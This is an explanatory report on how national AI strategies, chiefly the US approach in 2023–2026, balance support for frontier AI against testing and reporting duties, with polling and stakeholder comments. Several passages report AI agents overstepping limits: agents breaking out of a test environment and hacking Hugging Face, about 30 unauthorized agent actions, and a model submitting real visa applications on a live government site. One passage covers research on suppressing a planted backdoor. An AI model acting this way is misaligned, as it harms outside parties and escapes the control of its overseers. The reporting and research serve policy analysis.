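# How national AI strategies weigh frontier model capability against safety requirements

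## What governments choose between

A national AI strategy, such as the US AI Action Plan of 2025, is a government document or a linked set of orders and plans that sets priorities for artificial intelligence and assigns them to agencies. These strategies cover many subjects, including schools, chip factories and the use of AI in public services. For the most capable models, the main decisions are how much the government helps companies build them and how much testing, reporting and auditing it asks of those companies in return.

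Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and code or producing images. The model behind a chatbot like ChatGPT qualifies, but a program that only reads chest X-rays does not, however well it reads them. A model can lose its frontier status within months as more capable ones are developed.

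An older definition of "frontier AI", proposed by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *Frontier AI Regulation*, covers only highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the duties they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation, and suggested a very large amount of training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train a model) as a first proxy. Governments define the frontier differently. US Executive Order 14409, for example, covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through a classified benchmark. Defining the frontier by capability alone leaves open how dangerous a particular model is, which testing should determine.

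Capability support is anything a government does to help developers build stronger models, such as providing funding, computing power, energy, permits, government contracts or lighter rules. A safety requirement is a duty to test, report, disclose, secure or audit a model. A government can do a lot of both or little of either, so a strategy that gives developers generous support may also impose strict safety requirements.

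### Who acts

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic design and train models. The executive issues orders, buys AI systems and runs the agencies, while the legislature approves spending and writes laws. Testing institutes are newer public bodies that evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. The best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

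The division of labor matters most in the United States, where most leading developers are based. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) call on Congress to increase funding for the standards agency that houses CAISI and to make the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power and data, permanent by statute. The president can act sooner but has more limited means. They read the Defense Production Act as already allowing him to survey developers about their most capable models, including those used only internally.

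Binding rules in the United States normally need the support of both Congress and the president. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. Wiblin, who wants strong legislation, thinks 60 Senate votes for an AI bill are probably within reach and an override is not, at least for rules strict enough to be useful.

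### Three forms of safety requirement

A safety requirement may be voluntary. UK AISI, for example, tests frontier models because developers agree to let it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but notes that cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

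A government can also make a requirement a condition of support that developers want. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose that developers join an agreement, convened by the president, on when to withhold models with certain capabilities, and gain a defense against antitrust suits for taking part. Their proposal is not in force, but a government could attach similar conditions to a grant, a contract or a power connection. The weakness is that the requirement applies only to developers who want the benefit.

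The requirement may instead be mandatory, like the transparency duties that the European Union's AI Act imposes on providers of AI systems.

Most safety practices for frontier models are voluntary. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage risks from more capable models, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal duties. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had argued that self-regulation was a useful first step but unlikely to be enough. They wanted governments to add safety standards, reporting that shows regulators what developers are doing, and enforcement. By late 2026, at least one chief executive had publicly agreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation that would bind his company,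 Anthropic, and its competitors.

### Rivals, complements or neither

Whether a safety requirement holds back capability depends on what it uses up. The two can compete for time, staff and computing power, and events in 2026 give an example of each. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's safety requirements slow its releases; the company had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called this a substantial delay because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause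 and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). No government ordered any of this. The examples show that safety work uses scarce resources, but they do not measure how much a rule would use, since a rule might require less than these companies chose to do, or something else.

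Capability and safety can also be complements, so that more of one raises the value of the other. The usual argument is that adoption depends on trust. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AI will not spread through the British economy if people do not trust it, and that agents breaking out of test environments have already damaged that trust. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect businesses and the military to hold back from the most powerful models until they are confident these are reliable and controllable. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on a developer's AI model bear costs when it proves unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. This gives the developer a commercial reason to invest in safety even without a regulator.

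The trust argument is plausible, though its advocates mostly assert it without measuring the effect. It also overlooks that trust in AI is partly shared. A bad incident at one company can put customers off all of them, but each company pays for its own prevention. Developers will therefore tend to do less safety work than would be profitable for the industry as a whole. A common rule could correct that, so even someone interested only in growth could accept this case for regulation.

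Some safety requirements have almost no effect on capability. Legal protection for employees who report dangers uses no chips and little engineering time. A minimum standard can also have little effect on a developer that already exceeds it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a floor under safety investment, with performance as a separate attribute. A floor below current practice requires no change from the developer, but it also adds no safety, except by preventing later cuts below the floor.

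### When the trade-off is real

Economists' standard picture for choices like this is the production-possibility frontier (the term is unrelated to frontier models). With capability on one axis and safety on the other, the frontier is a curve through the best combinations that developers can reach with the chips, people and knowledge they have. Along the curve, more safety means less capability, and the slope shows how much less. A developer below the curve is wasting resources and could have more of both. Points beyond the curve are out of reach until resources grow or someone learns to do the work better.

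In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) describes an imaginary company that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its share. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent by taking five points from capability research would leave capability research with 45 percent and slow it by about 5 percent, since √(45/50) is about 0.95.

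The company could instead take the five points from the computing power that serves customers. New capabilities would then arrive on schedule, but people would have less access to the existing models. Safety research, capability development and customer use all draw on the same chips, and Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". In his baseline scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, and concentrating that research early, lowers the probability that humans lose control of AI from 75 to 51 percent. The 75 percent and the 50/5/45 split are both assumptions, so the result is not a forecast. Even with different numbers, describing the choice as "safety or innovation" would leave out customers' use of existing models.

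Politicians often speak as if developers were always on the curve and safety always meant giving up a lot of capability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes US Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In some cases the tradeoff is real. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, considers a government that promises both a maximum level of risk and a latest date for new capabilities. If it cannot keep both promises, it has to relax one, which is a move along the curve, unless safety techniques improve or the final model turns out less hazardous.

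The opposing argument is that the choice is a false dilemma. It has two versions, which need different evidence. Abiri's version is that developers are below the curve. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that unclear liability paralyzes companies, and that well-designed regulation often helps innovation. He relies largely on research into environmental rules, including Porter and van der Linde's 1995 claim that good regulation can prompt innovations that repay part or all of the cost of compliance. He also cites a later review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This research supports the claim that regulation can cost little better than the claim that it pays for itself, and none of it comes from companies training frontier models.

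Another view is that policy can make it possible to have more of both capability and safety. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring each developer of a frontier model to publish a miniature of it, with between 0.5 and 5 percent as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Outside researchers would develop safety techniques on the miniature, and developers would apply them to the full model. The paper, by researchers at the company Martian, puts the cost of a miniature with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, about 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training budget, and perhaps twice that with staff. The proposal's theory has a respectable basis in economics. Robert Solow showed in 1957 how better technology yields more output from the same inputs, and Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why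 private firms invest too little in knowledge that others can copy.

The doubtful step in the proposal is transferring techniques from small models to much larger ones. In one experiment that the paper cites, researchers found a way to suppress a hidden, planted misbehavior in a model of half a billion parameters, transferred it to models of 1.5 and 3 billion, and saw the misbehavior drop from nearly every trial to under 5 percent. Across the experiments of this kind in the paper, the larger model is at most about eight times the size of the smaller, but the proposal needs techniques to work on models 20 to 200 times larger. Upadhyay and colleagues admit that the largest models may behave in ways that no small model does. They have a good argument that the curve can move, but much weaker evidence that this particular rule would move it.

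Capability support also pushes the curve outward, since more chips allow more of both performance and safety, but the developer decides where on the new curve to settle. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. In this model, cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether performance or safety improves faster as computing power grows. A government that subsidizes data centers without conditions is therefore taking a risk with safety, even if it doesn't intend to.

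Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, according to polling that Wiblin cites, and the share among Republicans is almost as high. The polling gives little indication of how much delay they would accept, and nobody can yet tell them how much delay the rules would cause. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because models improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. Governments therefore have to weigh capability against safety without knowing how much of one they must give up to gain the other.

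### What a government does not control

Governments are also choosing on behalf of private companies, which finance and train most frontier models and decide when a training run starts, what it is for and how many people check the result. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an estimate that the private sector invests roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar allocated to NAIRR. This compares a whole industry with one public program, so it overstates the overall gap between private and public funding. Still, no plausible increase in NAIRR's budget would give the US government control of frontier development.

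Most other governments also have to deal with developers based abroad. The Commons committee observes that the majority of the most advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain can set terms for what companies sell in Britain, but it has far less say over how they train a model in California or Hangzhou.

A strategy therefore works mainly by changing companies' incentives or legal limits, and the instruments differ in who bears the cost. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines raise spending on safety without public money, but they cut the profits from adopting AI and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, and taxpayers fund them. Companies also respond to one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can produce a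 race to the bottom on safety. In his second essay, he described the opposite effect, in which a company known for responsible practices attracts recruits and its competitors copy it. Amodei runs an AI company and has an interest in the second account, which reflects well on companies like his. But both pressures exist before any government intervenes, and a rule that ignores them may change less than its drafters expect.

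To see what balance a country has struck, it helps to set aside the preamble of its strategy and ask four questions. What does the government support? Which models and developers do its safety requirements cover? What must those developers do, and can anyone make them do it? How much do the requirements cost, how much delay do they cause, and how much capability is given up to meet them?

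## What moved US priorities between 2023 and 2026

US policy on frontier models changed direction three times in under two years. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety and made American dominance the goal. In June 2026 he asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. That autumn his officials began demanding quick reports when AI agents break into other people's systems.

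Three causes could explain these changes: a new party in the White House, new evidence of what models can do, and incidents in which models caused problems. Each should affect policy differently. A change of party can shift policy through an election, without any news about AI. New evidence of capability should change policy before anyone is harmed, while incidents should lead to measures that address what went wrong.

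### A new president

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Among other provisions, it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions".

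On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". He told officials to find and undo any actions under Biden's 2023 AI order that conflicted with that goal, and gave them 180 days to write an action plan. The new order did not require developers to test or report anything.

Partisan politics explains this change almost completely. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, so the party had made its decision before the election and needed no new finding about AI to prompt it. The Trump administration later justified the repeal by objecting that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which was a complaint about rules that might follow, since the order had been in force for less than 15 months.

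The revocation was not a complete break with Biden's policy. The AI Safety Institute, set up by Biden's officials, kept evaluating models, and its work changed less than its name when the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal attention from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The agency's new name, which drops the word "safety", fits that description.

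### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the action plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three pillars. Under "Accelerate AI Innovation", agencies are to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding federal money. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers permits, federal land and electricity for data centers. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covers exporting American AI to allies, tightening controls on chips and, near the end, evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

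The White House counted more than 90 actions in its AI Action Plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103, probably because the plan's bullet points often contain more than one task.

Most of the plan is about building and selling AI, and the passages that bear on safety rarely use the word. One passage concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The administration wanted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the military, to lead a program on interpretability (research that tries to explain such outputs), systems for controlling AI, and making models robust against attack. Its case for the program was a defense version of the argument that safety and capability are complements. It held that armed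 forces cannot make full use of a model whose behavior they cannot predict when lives are at stake.

The plan also called for an "evaluations ecosystem". Agencies would publish guidelines for testing AI systems, build testbeds and meet with researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. The plan said regulators should, over time, "explore" using evaluations when applying existing law. CAISI would test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The administration thought such risks might arise "in the near future". It reasoned that because American models were ahead, any dangers testers found in them would be a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have.

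CAISI was to do this testing "in partnership with" developers, but the plan did not require them to cooperate and stated no penalty for refusing. The administration was firmer on other subjects. It wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", so a developer could lose federal business over its model's politics. It also wanted federally funded laboratories to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and customers, and it wanted this rule enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation.

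The Wilson Center checked progress on the 103 recommendations on August 27, 2026. It found a completed public output for seven, partial implementation of 54, and work in progress on nine, and it could not verify the other 33. Model evaluation had moved further than many other parts. CAISI had published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment with UK AISI of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center could not tell from public records how agencies use these findings. It also found no new enforcement mechanism for DNA screening, though some of that work may not be public.

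In the plan, written a year before AI agents broke into an outside company, the administration already expected AI to have dangerous cyber capabilities and wanted to test for them. It also asked the standards agency NIST to include AI in the frameworks that security teams use to respond when systems fail. Much of what the government did in 2026 therefore had a basis in its own earlier policy. Later events are needed to explain why it acted when it did and why it addressed cyberattacks first.

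### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations. *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Mythos* (Johnson, 2026) summarizes the company's safety documentation, according to which the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Engineers with no security training asked for working exploits in the evening and had them by morning. The same ability has defensive uses, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox.

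Johnson writes a personal blog, and the claims come from the company that built the model. But officials had heard similar claims directly. In March, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that the new system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people cited by the Wilson Center who were involved in the discussions.

The White House planned a signing ceremony for an AI order in May but called it off. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, in which he asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

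New evidence of capability best explains this change. The same president was in office, so party cannot account for it, and the Hugging Face break-in did not happen until a month later. The order's content also supports this explanation. The Action Plan had listed biological, chemical and nuclear risks alongside cyberattacks, but the new order singles out models only by their cyber capabilities, the area in which Mythos Preview had impressed people. If the administration had been worried about AI in general, it would have had little reason to leave out the other risks. This evidence from timing and content is circumstantial, and the abandoned signing suggests that the model's abilities did not settle the matter at once.

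Capability explains less about the form of the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had rescinded 16 months earlier, and describes the new order as expanding voluntary oversight but stopping short of licensing. The Trump administration, which had campaigned against mandatory AI rules, returned to early government access but made it voluntary, whereas Biden had required reports.

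Mythos Preview also made the government want such models for itself. On June 5, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directing the national security agencies to work with industry and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. A system that can break into any major operating system is both useful and dangerous to an intelligence service, so the same evidence strengthened the case for both testing and adopting these models.

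On June 12, ten days after choosing a voluntary framework, the administration imposed a mandatory restriction on one of the companies the framework was meant for. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's successor models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Johnson writes that Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone until the department lifted the ban two and a half weeks later. The Wilson Center traces the restriction to warnings from Anthropic's partners about jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a developer's safeguards. Again, the government acted on evidence of how a model might be misused, although no attack was known to have taken place.

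### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). These agents attacked a real company on their own initiative, whereas Mythos Preview had shown what a model could do when told to.

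*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the agents' actions reached an outside party. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took around four months to confirm another. Mitiga stands to gain from alarm about such cases, but the delays are specific enough for others to check.

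Trump's public statements on AI in this period were mixed. He repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and attributed the concern to "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In September he also said the government would watch the industry closely through the Justice Department. About a week later, on September 29, he signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on audits and internal controls, with the heads of six companies. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reported that he preferred self-regulation to government rules and wanted development to outpace China. His advisers included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

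On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, on October 4. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until his term as a special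 government employee ran out, takes part from outside, as does former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

In October, before the Force's first formal meeting, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live government website and used that instead. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. But the submissions had happened in May and August, and the Force's leaders responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, warning companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

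According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for its work. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third includes models that escape their developers' control, a risk that Executive Order 14409 had not singled out in June. The Force's own report to Trump will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

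Michael received the job of designing a protocol for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require these reports. According to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. A day later, NIST and two security agencies, CISA and the NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for developers in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The ninth is "Notify Government".

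Incidents explain these reporting measures well. The practices and the planned protocol address the failures that had occurred, agents acting without authorization and companies reporting late, and they followed the visa disclosure within days. The response to Hugging Face took more than two months. The Force's creation is harder to attribute to any single event. Trump announced plans for a task force in September, after the incidents, but also after Amodei had called for slower development with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and with an election approaching. The incidents probably lay behind much of this pressure. They did not produce a binding duty, and Trump's announcement gave the Force no stated enforcement power.

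In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, expects Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organization like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Nguyen thinks this can work only if outsiders help decide what counts as safe. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the task force lacks a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

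The Justice Department announced a separate task force on November 5. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate prosecutions for misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and companies, act as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force, and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". That wording is consistent with the Action Plan of July 2025.

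### Public opinion

Public opinion already favored caution before any of these changes, which counts against a fourth possible cause, pressure from voters. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favors caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 percent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 percent to speed it up. Trump still revoked Biden's order 18 months after the poll.

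In a nationally representative survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, four in five Americans said they would keep "rules for AI safety and data security" even if development slowed. The fieldwork ran from April 25 to May 5, 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. Nine percent preferred to develop capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents.

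The wording slightly favors the rules because it combines AI safety with data security, so a respondent who cares only about privacy would also choose to keep them. It also leaves out China, but pollsters who raised the subject still found majorities for caution. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters favored a careful approach to managing risks, while two in ten favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about losing the lead to China because of strict rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported that a majority still preferred the stricter regulation.

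Most of the 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey from mid-September, wanted AI development to slow down, and most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

The events of 2026 did little to change Americans' views on the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, before Mythos Preview, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in late September, after the Hugging Face break-in. In that poll, 64 percent thought development was too fast, 27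 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. The comparison is rough because 16 percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 31 percent approved. The sample was 2,140 adults, according to International Business Times UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026).

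Voters also disagree with the administration about how to make AI safe. In June 2026, when Trump issued his order relying on voluntary measures, they preferred mandatory pre-release review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one, according to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). AIPI campaigns for such rules, and its choice of wording may have affected the result, though probably not enough to reverse such a large margin.

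### The midterm elections

Even when public opinion on AI doesn't change, it can influence policy more if more people vote on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats took the Senate and won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. It cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and concludes that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI.

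It is less clear what the election gave a mandate for. The exit poll combined AI and data centers, and many communities oppose data centers because of electricity bills and local disruption, which are unrelated to whether models have dangerous capabilities. Wiblin, who would like the election to have been about AI, ranks it as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the vote. He thinks the Hugging Face hacks and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left with a warning about the technology, did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. If he is right, such incidents have influenced legislators more than the president.

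Trump's own position had shifted only slightly by early December. On December 3, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates with them, including the end of the year for hiring outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The next day, at a chip factory in Arizona, Trump said that super intelligence might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". In the same speech, he said that whoever wins super intelligence wins, according to RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026).

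Democrats want to go further. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists proposals for federal safety standards, independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". They have not agreed on a bill, and even with their new majorities they would need Republican votes to pass one in the Senate or override a veto. The Force's 120 days end around February 12, 2027, nearly six weeks after the new Congress convenes.

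## What companies, investors and civil society asked for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited the public, including companies, investors and campaign groups, to comment on its AI Action Plan before officials wrote it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the request for information (RFI) on February 6, and the comment period ended on March 15.

The invitation was open-ended, though it named data centers, chips, open-source development and government procurement among its topics, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). It also made the administration's preferences clear. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that OSTP's principal deputy director, Lynne Parker, called it the "first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance". The government's page for the comments, NITRD's *Comments Received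 in Response to: Request for Information*, lists a second aim, to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. These aims gave supporters of new safety requirements a reason to present them as serving American dominance, and many of them did so.

The White House (2025) published 10,068 comments in April, after officials had removed duplicates and off-topic submissions. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to sort them (*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?*, 2025). It attributed 9,313 to individuals, about 95 percent of whom wrote about AI and copyright. It also identified 721 submissions from organizations as likely to contain substantive ideas, and extracted 4,784 recommendations. Of these, 1,129 dealt with infrastructure and 605 with gathering evidence about risks.

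The organizations agreed on much of the support they wanted for developing more capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks all asked for more electricity for data centers and faster construction. They disagreed about what developers should do in return, largely because they were concerned about different dangers.

### Speed and rivalry with China

OpenAI (2025) argued that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking, and cited R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released earlier that year. It proposed that developers let the Commerce Department study their models and learn about their risks on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, the government would give developers classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to federal contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. A single office, perhaps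 a remodeled AI Safety Institute, would handle the companies' dealings with the government.

This trade covered testing, reporting and regulation. Government testers could examine models if developers agreed, and anything developers shared would have strong legal protection. OpenAI acknowledged that only Congress can displace state law. It counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures so far that year and warned that such laws would help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones.

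That argument is partly right. California can fine a company in San Francisco more easily than one in Hangzhou, so the same rule may burden the American company more. But the 781 bills had only been introduced, they covered every subject connected with AI, and most bills never become law. OpenAI did not say how many would affect the training or testing of a frontier model, or how much delay they would cause.

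Google also wanted federal law to displace state laws that affect frontier models. According to the online journal Just Security, which compared the main submissions, Google was willing to work with the government and other developers on evaluating security threats. It opposed rules that would force companies to disclose trade secrets or details of a model's design, and warned that attackers could use such details to get around safeguards. It accepted that some minimal disclosures about things like synthetic media might be justified. It also wanted liability for misuse to fall on the business that deploys a model in its own product, since the developer often cannot see or control what that business does.

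Investors wanted even less regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged the government to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors" and not to regulate model development until concrete harms appear. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), quotes the firm's complaint about "complex compliance regimes based on the math that an engineer uses". The firm expected such regimes to deter small companies from innovating and to make no difference to whether a criminal who commits fraud with AI is liable. True Ventures, another investor, opposed making developers pay for harm that other people cause with their models.

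Punishing misuse works best when prosecutors can find the person who misused a model. It is less useful when a model does harm that nobody asked for. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, there was no criminal user to punish, and the developer was the obvious party to hold responsible.

OpenAI applied the argument about China to copyright as well. The US doctrine of fair use allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission, and OpenAI wanted the government to keep AI training covered by it. If Chinese developers could use everything and American ones could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Thousands of individuals asked for nearly the opposite, and many of them regarded unlicensed training as theft.

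### Trust as a condition of adoption

Microsoft and IBM, which sell technology to large organizations, put more emphasis on their customers' confidence. In the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote, Microsoft said that wide adoption requires trust both in how the technology performs and in the ability of people and organizations to deploy it successfully. It wanted the government to give NIST enough money to develop ways of measuring AI systems. Both companies supported sector-specific rules that were proportionate to risk and built on existing law, and referred to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide.

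IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments of high-risk systems to mandatory third-party audits. It also asked for separate duties for the developer of a model and the business that deploys it, with controls concentrated on the uses that pose the greatest risk to people.

The argument from trust does not by itself favor voluntary standards. A hospital buying an AI system cannot easily check a developer's claims about its own tests, and a developer that has tested very little has good reason to keep its claims vague. The hospital can trust a voluntary standard only if someone verifies which companies follow it. Audits, which IBM did not want to make mandatory, would be one way to do that.

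The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had a different commercial reason to want a federal testing body. It saw government safety work as a way to avoid more regulation. According to Just Security, the center wanted to "preserve but refocus" the AI Safety Institute, which would provide national safety standards. Without those standards, it expected states to respond to AI risks with conflicting rules.

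### Testing for national security

Among the large developers, Anthropic (2025) came closest to asking for mandatory tests. It expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It wrote that the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems pose them.

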